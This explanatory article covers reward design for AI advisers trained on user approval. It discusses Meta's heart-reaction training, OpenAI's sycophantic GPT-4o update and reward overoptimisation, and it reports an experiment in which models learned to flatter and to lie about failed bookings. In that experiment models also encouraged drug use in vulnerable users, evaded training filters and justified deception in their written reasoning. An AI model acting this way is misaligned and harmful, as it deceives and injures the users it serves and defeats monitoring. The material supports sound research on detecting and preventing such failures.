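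### Changing the question

Experiments can test whether people judge rewards or decisions. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), earlier work by Knox's group, found that a model based on departures from the best decision described people's preferences better than one based on summed rewards. A designer can also try to influence which of these they judge.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested three questions about pairs of routes for a delivery vehicle. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path had better immediate outcomes moved people's answers towards summed reward (p < 0.05). Asking which path reflected better decision-making moved them only slightly towards advantage, and the difference was not significant with nine people in each group.

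In a version with random events, a question meant to draw attention to where the vehicle ended up had the unintended effect of making people judge its decisions more. Teaching people to calculate the relevant quantity had larger effects, but those who learned to judge decisions didn't carry the habit over to a new game, possibly because they were tired. Questions are easy to reword, but these results give little reason to rely on rewording alone.

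### Questions about each rewarded step

Before rewarding a step in an advisory conversation, a designer can ask:

- Would the user still want this step if nothing came of it? Most people would still want a polite answer, but nobody wants an appointment that never takes place.
- Can the adviser earn the reward again without getting the user any further? A health app that earns a point per booking can cancel and rebook.
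- What can the adviser still earn once the user has succeeded? If the answer is nothing, even a small reward for an earlier step may be enough to hold the user there.
- Does the adviser lose the credit when the progress disappears or the conversation ends? It should lose the credit for a booking if the user cancels, and pay it back when the final outcome arrives.
- Did the rater judge the situation or the adviser's latest decision? If it was the decision, the designer should use the score to choose between replies and not add it up over the conversation.
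- What does the rater believe the step will lead to, and is that true?

If a step has no value in itself and the adviser can repeat it, the safest choice is to reward only the result. For the health app, that might mean giving a reward when the patient gets treatment. If that happens too rarely for the adviser to learn from, the designer can give the booking a potential.

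## Combining user approval with other rewards

User approval is usually one reward among several. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists some of what the company rewards when it trains ChatGPT: whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its published rules of behaviour, and whether users like them. The developer has to decide how much each one counts.

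### How the weight decides the answer

The simplest method is to multiply approval by a weight w and add it to the rest:

total reward = main reward + w × approval

Here the main reward combines the scores for helpfulness, accuracy and safety. In the shop with no 8K sets, suppose the plain answer scores 0.7 on the main reward and the overstated one 0.5, because it is polite and safe but false. Shoppers give the plain answer an approval of 0.1 and the overstated one 0.9. (The numbers are invented.)

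| Answer | Main reward | Approval | Total, w = 0.1 | Total, w = 0.25 | Total, w = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.725 | 0.73 |
| Overstated | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.725 | 0.77 |

The plain answer scores 0.2 higher than the overstated answer on the main reward and 0.8 lower on approval, so the overstated answer earns the higher total once w is above 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Raising w from 0.2 to 0.3 looks like a small adjustment, but it makes the combined reward favor lying about the television.

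The weight w above which the worse answer wins depends on the question. If the better answer leads by only 0.05 on the main reward and trails by 0.5 on approval, a weight of 0.1 makes them tie. If users also prefer the better answer, no weight changes the result. Raising w therefore flips the answers to a few questions first, mostly those where the main reward barely separates good answers from bad ones. These flips are hard to see in an average. If 2% of questions flip and each flip lowers the main reward by 0.2, the average falls by only 0.004.

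The effect of the weight also depends on the scale of the scores. If the designer stretches approval from a range of 0 to 1 to a range of −1 to 1, the gap in the example doubles to 1.6 and the tipping point halves to 0.125. Retraining the approval model can accidentally have the same effect if its scores spread out more. A weaker accuracy check also lowers the tipping point. If the plain answer's whole lead comes from a check that catches false claims, and the check starts to miss half of them, the average lead drops to 0.1 and the tipping point is again 0.125.

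### Meta's heart reactions

The most detailed public account of a company training on its users' approval is Meta's *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which describes training on reactions to the Meta AI chatbot. Users can press and hold a message to add a heart, and they do this for about 0.1% of messages.

The researchers compared hearts with thumbs up and thumbs down by checking which best predicted whether new users would still be active 8 to 14 days after their first day. They controlled for factors such as how many prompts a user sent on the first day. A heart ratio 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. The same increase was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs up and 7% lower odds for thumbs down. The researchers chose hearts partly for this reason and partly because hearts are plentiful at Meta's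 scale and easy to interpret. The regression doesn't show whether the messages that earned hearts made people stay, or whether people who already liked the chatbot both gave more hearts and stayed.

Next, they trained a classifier of the kind described earlier to predict the chance that a message would get a heart, using a million messages chosen so that 10% had hearts. Given one message with a heart and one without, the classifier ranked the hearted one higher about 85% of the time. Longer answers scored only slightly higher (a correlation of 0.10), so training was unlikely to produce padding.

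They also tested whether the classifier could predict how users would react to a new model. They used it to score answers to the same 10,000 prompts from ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of them trained directly for hearts. The versions' average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in how often users gave hearts when Meta tested those versions.

The researchers started with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. For each prompt, the model generated four answers, and the researchers trained it on the one that a reward model scored highest. Separate reward models scored helpfulness, safety and the chance of a heart. Each had its own set of prompts, so the weights were more like shares of the training effort than weights in a sum, as in the shop example. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 throughout, while the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Meta then randomly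 assigned users to one of the three versions, with at least a million prompts for each.

| Measure | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart rate among users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Wrongful refusals on test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

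The increases in hearts are large in relative terms, but hearts remained very rare. They rose from about 1,000 per million messages to 1,097 in one case and 1,280 in the other. The smaller increase is quite uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7% to 19%. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, and one user can leave many hearts.

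Han and colleagues describe the losses in helpfulness as 4% and 16%. Those percentages don't mean much, since a reward model fitted to comparisons has no natural zero, so the differences of 0.07 and 0.25 are more informative. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an answer that trails by 0.25 loses about 56% of comparisons, which is a real but moderate loss. Safety violations rose by about the same amount at both weights, but the researchers give no margin of error for these increases.

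### "Bye, sending love"

The most visible change was that answers became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The model also began to say goodbye when the user wasn't ending the conversation. In one example, a user greeted the model partway through a conversation, and in a high-scoring answer it said it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. At the higher weight, the model sometimes said "bye" on every turn, mostly when the user's message was unclear.

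The classifier had learned this from real behaviour. People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. They do so because the conversation went well and is over, so saying goodbye sooner doesn't improve it. Both versions trained for hearts also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. An adviser in the television shop that learned to ask fewer questions might never find out which resolution the shopper needs.

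The goodbyes can't account for most of the extra hearts. If an answer with "bye" is twice as likely to get a heart, then raising the share of such answers from 0.72% to 2.8% should raise the overall heart rate by only about 2%. The other 26 points or so must have come from elsewhere, presumably the warmer tone. Banning the word would therefore remove the sign that made people suspicious but leave most of the shift in place.

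Meta's researchers found that trying several weights and picking a moderate one effectively limited the problem. For future work, they suggest counting the heart score only when the helpfulness score is high. In the shop example, the designer could ignore approval for any answer scoring below 0.6 on the main reward. The overstated answer would then stay at 0.5 no matter how large w was, and the plain answer would score higher. Like the limits on false claims discussed earlier, this works only if the main reward detects the false claim.

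### What a correlation of 0.95 can show

The classifier predicted hearts well, and still did after training. The two versions trained on it raised its average score by 18% and 33%, and the live heart rate by 9.7% and 28%. The score increases were larger than the increases in heart rate, but they ranked the two versions correctly. The higher scores did not come from answers that exploited the reward model and that real users disliked.

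The correlation shows that the classifier can predict which version will get more hearts. It doesn't show that the users were better served, because it would be just as high if people gave hearts to charming answers that were wrong. Han and colleagues come close to concluding otherwise when they call hearts a solid proxy for satisfaction, although they also say that they don't claim to optimise satisfaction directly.

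There are good reasons to doubt that more hearts meant better help here. The classifier was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and the researchers considered it useful only for tone and style. It sometimes gave justified refusals low scores, because people rarely send a heart after being refused. Under every version, about 99.9% of messages got no heart, so the experiment provides almost no direct evidence of what most users thought of most answers.

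The link with retention doesn't show that the product helped users either, because people also return to products that flatter them or keep them company. To find that out, Meta would have needed to check some outcomes, as Liang and colleagues did for shoppers. It could have checked whether the advice was correct, or whether people who followed it were glad they had.

Using the classifier to block a release, as the researchers propose, is more defensible. A new version that users like much less probably has something wrong with it. The researchers would combine this check with others for helpfulness, factuality and safety, because the heart score alone would give too much weight to positive tone.

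### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a much more public problem with approval. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and, by OpenAI's description, also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions late that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

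The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of the chatbot's memory of past conversations, and an additional reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that they may have contributed to sycophancy when combined. It believed that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It said that user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable answers, and so likely amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence that it did so broadly.

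The shop example shows how changes that are harmless separately can add up. Suppose a designer adds three new rewards, each with a weight of 0.1 and each favouring the overstated answer by 0.8. Each reward reduces the plain answer's lead of 0.2 by 0.08. If the designer tests them separately, or even in pairs, the plain answer still wins, because two rewards reduce its lead by only 0.16. All three reduce it by 0.24, so the overstated answer wins. OpenAI says it often tests minor adjustments independently and then combines them, which could let this problem go unnoticed.

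Whether it happened that way is unknown, because OpenAI published neither the weights nor a comparison with the thumbs reward removed. Its first, shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gave a simpler cause, namely that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. In an A/B test, where a small number of users got the new version, those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, although they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the positive test results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update.

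That A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem, because its measures included thumbs, users' choices between two answers, and how much people used the product. If training on thumbs makes a model more agreeable, and people give agreeable answers a thumbs-up, the model will score better on a test based on thumbs. According to the New York Times, as quoted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns but was overruled when A/B testing showed that users kept coming back.

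### What OpenAI promised, and what followed

OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, block a release even when the A/B results are good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model first, and announce even subtle updates. In its first explanation, it had said it would revise how it uses feedback, to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

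The last of these promises depends on how the company measures long-term satisfaction. A rating from someone who has lived with a decision would improve on a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but a count of return visits might not. The Decoder's February 2026 article *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, which draws on reports in the Wall Street Journal and the New York Times, describes daily and weekly return rates as ChatGPT's decisive measures of success when the update was developed.

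Other evidence suggests that the April update wasn't the whole problem. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a New York Times report reprinted in The Star, dates one of the first warnings to March, when OpenAI's leaders received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them better than any person ever had. The Decoder reports that the restored version was still sycophantic, and that OpenAI had trained updates to GPT-4o on millions of users' choices between slightly different answers. If so, users' approval was already shaping the model before the company added thumbs ratings as a separate reward, and removing that reward would not undo the earlier influence.

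OpenAI retired GPT-4o in ChatGPT in February 2026. The company says GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. The figure is OpenAI's own measurement, and it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from changing the rewards.

### Continuous training on users' reactions

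Developers kept using user feedback after the episode. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues at Cursor described a much faster process, in which they collect user reactions to the current version of their coding agent, Composer, turn them into rewards, update the model and release the result as often as every five hours. Before each release, they run a set of coding tests on the new version to check for significant regressions.

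In an A/B test, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Whether an edit stays is closer to an outcome than a heart reaction is, since a programmer who deletes an edit has usually found something wrong with it. The gains are small, and the company gives no margins of error.

They argue correctly that if the reward captures what users want, a model that scores higher is better by definition. But their own reports of Composer dodging penalties show how easily a reward can fail to capture that. They are more convincing when they predict that, as agents take on longer tasks, users will respond less often, but each response will concern a finished piece of work instead of a single edit. That would move the feedback towards hindsight without anybody having to simulate an outcome. An adviser could gain something similar if it stayed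 with the shopper until the television was installed.

### Keeping the adviser near its starting point

Besides choosing weights, developers limit how far training can move a model. The usual measure of distance is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same answers:

KL = sum over answers of π(answer) × ln[π(answer) / π₀(answer)]

Here π₀ is the starting model and π is the trained model. The distance is 0 if they are identical. If the starting model gives the overstated answer 10% of the time and the trained model always gives it, the distance is ln(1/0.1), or about 2.3.

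The algorithm then maximises the average reward minus τ × KL, where τ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this rule has a simple form:

π(answer) is proportional to π₀(answer) × exp(reward / τ)

Suppose the starting adviser gives the plain answer 90% of the time and the overstated one 10%. With the rewards from the first table, training leads to these shares of plain answers:

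| Weight on approval | Strong penalty (τ = 0.1) | Weak penalty (τ = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97% | nearly 100% |
| 0.3 | 86% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 55% | nearly 0% |

At a weight of 0.3 the overstated answer has the higher reward, yet with a strong penalty the adviser still gives the plain answer 86% of the time. The penalty therefore gives some protection against a badly chosen weight, but it only slows the shift toward overstated answers and can't reverse it, since 86% is still below the starting 90%. It also holds back improvements when the weight is well chosen. And because it preserves the starting model's behavior, an adviser that flatters users at the start will tend to keep flattering them.

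*Early stopping* is a cruder way to limit the distance. The developer ends training while the model is still close to its starting point, even though the reward is still rising.

### The curve that rises and then falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic study of how much optimisation against a reward model is too much. Collecting enough human judgements would have been very expensive, so the researchers used a large reward model, which they called the "gold" model, in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train smaller reward models as proxies. They then optimised against a proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

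The proxy's score kept rising. The gold score rose too at first, then levelled off and fell, a pattern that they call *overoptimisation*. They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning and the other was *best-of-n*, which generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold scores followed

best-of-n: gold score = d(a − bd)

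reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b ln d)

where a and b are constants that depend on the proxy and the method. They chose the first formula from tests with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000.

For best-of-n the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so the curve is easy to calculate. Take a = 1 and b = 0.2, and let the proxy's score be 1.2 × d, since it grew roughly in proportion to d (again, the numbers are invented):

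| Answers to choose from | d | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 150 | 2 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 1,400 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 1.25 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 3.6 | 1.2 |

Increasing the number of answers from 150 to 22,000 raises the proxy's score by half but doesn't change the gold score. A developer who saw only the third column would think the extra effort had helped.

Part of the gap comes from picking answers that scored well by luck. If the noise in the proxy has the same variance as true quality, and both follow a normal distribution, only half of any predicted gain is real. True quality would still rise with the proxy score, so this kind of noise can't explain the fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy will keep rewarding length after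 it stops helping. The goodbyes at Meta are an example of another kind of error they list, in which a feature correlates with quality but doesn't cause it.

More comparisons and larger proxies both delay the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies learned almost nothing useful. Fresh data should also help. The researchers calculated that splitting the same total distance into k rounds, with new ratings and a new proxy in each, raises the final score by b × d × ln k. This assumes that a and b stay the same from round to round, which they hadn't tested. The calculation suggests one advantage of a five-hour cycle like Cursor's.

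The KL penalty was less useful than its popularity suggests. It made the gold score settle earlier but did not improve the score at any given distance, so it worked like early stopping. The researchers warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

### Later work on how far to go

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that methods such as DPO have the same problem, even though they have no separate reward model. Win rates judged by GPT-4 followed the same curve as in reinforcement learning. A correction that discouraged long answers didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

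*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that whether a KL penalty can fail altogether depends on how common very large errors in the reward are. If errors become rare quickly enough as they get larger, as with a normal distribution, a suitable penalty works. Otherwise, some policies can earn an enormous reward while being no more useful than the starting model.

To see why, suppose one worthless answer has a starting probability of one in a million and a score that is 1,000 too high. Training that raises its probability to 1% adds about 10 to the average reward but only about 0.08 to the KL divergence, because the other 99% of answers barely change. The reward models Kwa and colleagues examined didn't seem to have errors of this kind. A designer can also rule them out by using a reward with a fixed range, such as the predicted probability of a thumbs up. A fixed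 range doesn't help with flattery, which can raise the reward without enormous scores.

The newest result connects the distance to the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an upper limit on the gain from training with M comparisons and a divergence of at most K. Leaving out constants, it is

√(the smaller of ln M and K)

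Increasing K stops helping once K passes roughly ln M, where M is the number of comparisons, and beyond that it only adds a risk of overoptimisation. Both ln M and √(ln M) grow slowly. Doubling the comparisons adds about 0.7 to ln M, which in best-of-n terms justifies choosing among about twice as many answers. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(ln M) by only 40%.

The researchers tested the part of the formula that concerns data, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. Their curve explained between 95% and 99% of the variation in the best gold score. For the smallest proxy, a formula with ln M instead of √(ln M) did almost as well, so the exact shape is less certain than the finding that returns diminish quickly. So far they have tested it only with methods for selecting among answers the model had already written, not with human raters or by training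 the model.

### Two gaps, and which one a penalty can close

In all these curves, "true quality" means the score from a larger model or GPT-4. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this as their main limitation. Their gold model stands in for human raters, who can choose answers that only appear to match what they want.

An adviser can therefore drift from the user's goal for two reasons. Its reward model may predict ratings badly, and the ratings may be a poor guide to whether the user was helped. More comparisons, fresh ratings and a limit on KL divergence address the first problem. Meta's use of hearts mostly illustrates the second. The rate of hearts was still rising at the highest weight, so by that measure the developers hadn't trained too far, but the helpfulness score had been falling since the first increase in weight.

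The same is true of deciding when to stop training. A shop could save a copy of its adviser at regular intervals and release the best one. New star ratings will show whether the reward model still predicts stars, but not whether the adviser earns them with false claims. To check that, the shop has to test each copy in conversations where the shop knows what was in stock and what the shopper ended up with. The falling utility in Liang and colleagues' simulated marketplace suggests that the best copy may be a very early one.

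## Testing a trained adviser for flattery, manipulation and poor outcomes

A designer can start testing before training begins, because the reward already exists. The designer can find the conversations it scores highest and ask people whether those were the good ones.

### Comparing two rankings of the same conversations

People rank a set of finished conversations, software ranks the same conversations by total reward, and the designer compares the two orders. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a score for this comparison, the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*. A trajectory is a complete sequence of states and actions, which for an adviser is a whole conversation. The coefficient covers every pair that people have ranked:

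coefficient = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)]

- P is the number of pairs that people and the reward put in the same order;
- Q is the number they put in opposite orders;
- X is the number of pairs that only the reward ties;
- Y is the number that only people tie.

The coefficient is 1 if the two orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. (Statisticians know the formula as Kendall's tau-b.)

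Muslimani and colleagues illustrate the coefficient with a self-driving car. A safe trip earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. A car that crashes on one trip in ten averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so it scores higher than the parked car, though most people would rather the car stayed parked. These four options form six pairs, and the reward's ranking matches people's on the other five, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

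As the crashing car shows, the method also works with averages over many trips or conversations. In the shop with no 8K sets, somebody who knew the outcomes would rank the plain answer first, the vague one second and the overstated one last. The scoring rules from the section on cut-offs compare with that ranking as follows:

| Reward | Order of answers | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Average stars | Plain, overstated, vague | 0.33 |
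| Cut-off at 3 | Vague, then a tie | 0 |
| Cut-off at 4 | Overstated, plain, vague | −0.33 |
| Cut-off at 5 | Plain, then a tie | 0.82 |
| Cut-off at 4, minus 0.3 per false claim | Plain, overstated, vague | 0.33 |
| Cut-off at 4, minus 0.6 per false claim | Plain, vague, overstated | 1 |

The plain answer scores highest under both deductions, so a fully trained adviser would give it. Under the smaller deduction, the false claim still scores higher than the vague answer, which matters if training stops early. Muslimani and colleagues give a similar reason for measuring the degree of alignment instead of checking only the best policy.

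Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the coefficient. Neither does potential-based shaping, as long as both conversations in each pair start from the same state. Shaping subtracts the potential of the starting state from each conversation's total reward. If one shopper arrives knowing the exact model they want and another arrives with no idea, shaping can subtract different amounts and reverse the order of the two totals. The shop should therefore ask people to compare different answers to the same shopper.

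### The study with 11 practitioners

To test whether the coefficient helps designers, Muslimani and colleagues recruited 11 people experienced in reinforcement learning to choose between pairs of reward functions for Hungry-Thirsty, a game on a 4 × 4 grid in which an agent must find food and water to avoid hunger. Each participant first saw a ranking of 12 trajectories, supposedly from an expert on the game. A choice was correct if agents trained on the chosen reward played better than agents trained on the other one.

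Participants who saw only the reward functions chose correctly 65% of the time, and more than half of them did no better than chance. Accuracy was 93% with the coefficient and 95% with the coefficient plus a chart of the rankings. Participants also found the task easier with the coefficient, rating its workload at 1.96 rather than 3.19 on a scale from 1 to 7.

The "expert" ranking came from the game's own score, so it was always right and nobody had to spend time producing it. The study shows, unsurprisingly, that people choose better rewards when they have a summary of a correct ranking. A correct ranking is harder to get for an adviser. Raters who judge the three answers at the end of the chat might well put the overstated one first, the plain one second and the vague one last. The coefficient for the cut-off at 4 would then be 1 instead of −0.33. The researchers warn that the coefficient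 can mislead when people's stated preferences are wrong, so the raters need to know how each purchase turned out.

The choice of conversations also matters. In Hungry-Thirsty, coefficients from 12 trajectories agreed closely with those from 1,200, but conversations vary far more than moves on a small grid. Muslimani and colleagues recommend including different kinds of behaviour, which they got from agents partly trained on several rewards. A shop could do the same, and should include plenty of conversations where the truth is disappointing.

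Even then, a reward with a fairly high coefficient can have a serious fault. Twelve conversations make 66 pairs. Suppose a reward orders eleven conversations correctly but moves the worst one, a false claim of 8K, from last place to first. That reverses 11 pairs, and the coefficient is (55 − 11)/66, or 0.67 again. Training will push the adviser towards whatever the reward ranks first, so a designer should read the top-ranked conversations as well as checking the coefficient.

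### Searching for answers the reward prefers

A ranking covers only the conversations somebody thought to include. The designer can search more widely by running best-of-n selection on difficult questions and counting the faults in the answers the reward model scores highest.

Anthropic's researchers report a test of this kind in *Who's in Charge?*. They wrote 360 prompts meant to draw out disempowering answers, such as a direct verdict when a user hands a moral decision to the assistant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each prompt, and another model labelled the disempowering ones. A reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers then picked from larger and larger groups of the answers to each prompt.

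The share of disempowering answers among the reward model's picks hardly changed as the groups it chose from grew. It behaved like neither of the two selectors the researchers used for comparison, one that always avoided such answers where it could and one that always chose them. A developer who assumed that training for honesty and harmlessness would discourage these answers could have learned from this test that it probably wouldn't.

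Choosing among 32 answers is a mild form of optimisation, and reinforcement learning can move a model much further from its starting point. The test also finds only faults that the starting model already shows occasionally. A fault that occurs in one answer in 10,000 will appear about once in the set of 11,520.

### Following users to the outcome

During training, the designer can assign each saved copy of the adviser to a random group of users and follow those users until the outcome is known. In the television shop, the designer would record the star rating when the chat ends and check after delivery whether the set suited the customer.

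Suppose the shop follows 400 shoppers for each copy and gets these results (the figures are invented):

| Copy | Average stars | Average true utility | Correlation between stars and utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 3.4 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 3.7 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 4.3 | −0.15 | 0.02 |

Copy 2 has the highest true utility, but a designer who saw only the star ratings would release copy 4. On average, copy 4's customers would have done better if they had bought nothing.

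The correlation compares shoppers who used the same copy of the adviser. At first, most shoppers who give high ratings end up with a suitable set. As the adviser learns to please people regardless of what they buy, the ratings predict the outcome less well, and by copy 4 they don't predict it at all. The 200-person shopping study found the same thing for the adviser trained on immediate feedback.

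The designer should choose a rule for stopping before seeing any results, because it is tempting to explain away a fall in utility when the ratings look good. One workable rule is:

1. Compare each new copy's average utility with the best so far.
2. Stop if the new copy is worse by more than the margin of error, or if two copies in a row fail to beat the best.
3. Test the best copy on a new group of users before releasing it.

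If individual utilities have a standard deviation of 0.8, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two groups of n shoppers is

1.96 × 0.8 × √(2/n)

The margin is 0.11 with 400 shoppers per copy. Copy 3 is worse than copy 2 by 0.13, which is more than the margin, so the shop stops training and returns to copy 2. With 100 shoppers per copy, the margin would be 0.22, and the shop would train for another round before noticing the problem. The third step matters because the highest of several noisy averages usually overestimates the true value, as happens with Q-learning's estimates.

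The rule leaves out the correlation between ratings and outcomes because it can fall when the adviser is doing well. If almost every customer ends up with a suitable television, outcomes barely differ, so there is little for the ratings to predict. The correlation can also be high for a poor adviser if its customers all realise straight away how bad the advice was. A falling correlation is still a good reason to read the conversations that got high ratings but led to bad purchases.

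When outcomes take months, the shop could use simulated outcomes to decide when to stop training. It could then track outcomes for real customers who use the chosen copy before giving it to everyone.

The average can also miss harm to a small group. If an adviser misleads 2% of its users and lowers the utility of each by a full point, average utility falls by only 0.02. By the formula above, the shop would need about 12,000 shoppers per copy to reduce the margin of error to 0.02. If the designer can guess which users are at risk, testing the adviser on them directly takes far fewer shoppers.

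### Training on thumbs in four simulated settings

The clearest evidence that training can produce such an adviser comes from Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to be safe. In each round, the latest version of the model talked to simulated users, another language model scored its messages as a user might, and the researchers trained it on the conversations with the best and worst scores. They used Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from individual thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it doesn't need two answers to the same prompt.

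There were four settings:

- In *therapy talk*, a user describes a temptation, such as drinking or gambling, and rewards the chatbot for encouraging it.
- In *booking assistance*, the chatbot tries to book something for the user, but its booking tool returns an error that the user can't see.
- In *action advice*, a user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Users who try it enjoy it at first and then rate the rest of the conversation more highly.
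- In *political questions*, the wording of a question reveals the user's opinions, and the user rewards agreement.

Before training, the model behaved almost entirely well except in action advice, where it already gave some bad answers. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. In therapy talk, the model encouraged drug use, theft and violence. In action advice, it left out the harmful consequences of what the user was considering, and many more users went ahead.

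In booking assistance, users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted that a booking had failed, so the model learned to claim success. It also sometimes tried to discourage the user from travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather, or acted as if it had never tried to book. This is close to what Lang and colleagues predicted for an agent that can hide its error messages from the person rating it.

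Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful with this training. The researchers also tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training became unstable and produced no more harm than training on one or two turns. They suspect their training method wasn't good enough for longer conversations, so the result is weak evidence about what a better method would produce.

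### Harm aimed at 2% of users

In the first version of these experiments, every simulated user rewarded the harmful behaviour. That is unrealistic for therapy talk, since many people who want to stop drinking would object to a chatbot that told them to drink. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the users into two groups. Users whose profiles described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot rewarded such encouragement, while those described as independent did not.

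Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everybody else appropriate advice. This also happened when the profiles didn't mention gullibility, so the model must have picked up other cues.

The researchers then gave their trained models standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Scores often hardly changed, even for models trained on users who all rewarded harm. When 2% of users rewarded harm, the therapy model's scores were no different from the original model's. These tests use fixed questions without the profiles that trigger the behaviour, and most don't resemble a therapy conversation.

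The shop could easily miss the same fault. Suppose its adviser falsely claims 8K to half of the most trusting 2% of shoppers and to nobody else. The overall rate of false claims is 1%, just within the example limit in the section on penalties. In a random sample of 500 conversations, about five would contain a false claim.

A better test keeps the questions the same and changes only the user's profile. The tester has the adviser answer 200 questions from a shopper who usually accepts its suggestions, and the same 200 from a shopper who usually checks the product sheet. The adviser in this example would make about 100 false claims in the first set and none in the second. The test works only if the tester correctly guesses what kind of user triggers the behaviour. The tester could guess more easily by starting with the highest-rated training conversations, which show which users reward which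 answers. Outside testers usually can't do this because only the developer has those conversations.

### Safety training and filters that backfired

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to prevent the harm. They first mixed standard safety data into each round of training. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. But it improved the models' scores on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have concluded the problem was solved.

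They then used GPT-4o-mini to filter out training conversations it classified as harmful. They tried several versions, including one that used a five-point scale and one that turned the harmful conversations into negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every setting. In therapy talk and political questions, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, yet the model still became harmful by learning from borderline cases that had passed the filter.

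In booking assistance, filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead, which was harder for the filter to detect. This may also have made testing harder, because a user who decided against a trip may never suspect anything, whereas a traveller with no ticket will discover the lie at the airport at the latest.

A language model that read conversations after training, like one that filtered them beforehand, could identify open encouragement of drug use but often missed the subtler behaviour in booking assistance and action advice.

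The model's written reasoning wasn't a reliable warning either. When the researchers let a trained therapy model reason in writing before answering, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. It often planned to deceive the user for the user's benefit, and only rarely stated a harmful aim. A monitor searching for malicious plans would miss most cases. The researchers add that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

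### The objection that the users weren't real

All the feedback in these experiments came from simulated users. The researchers wrote the instructions that made these users reward harmful responses, so it may seem unsurprising that the model learned to produce them. The researchers also concede that the action advice setting is unrealistic.

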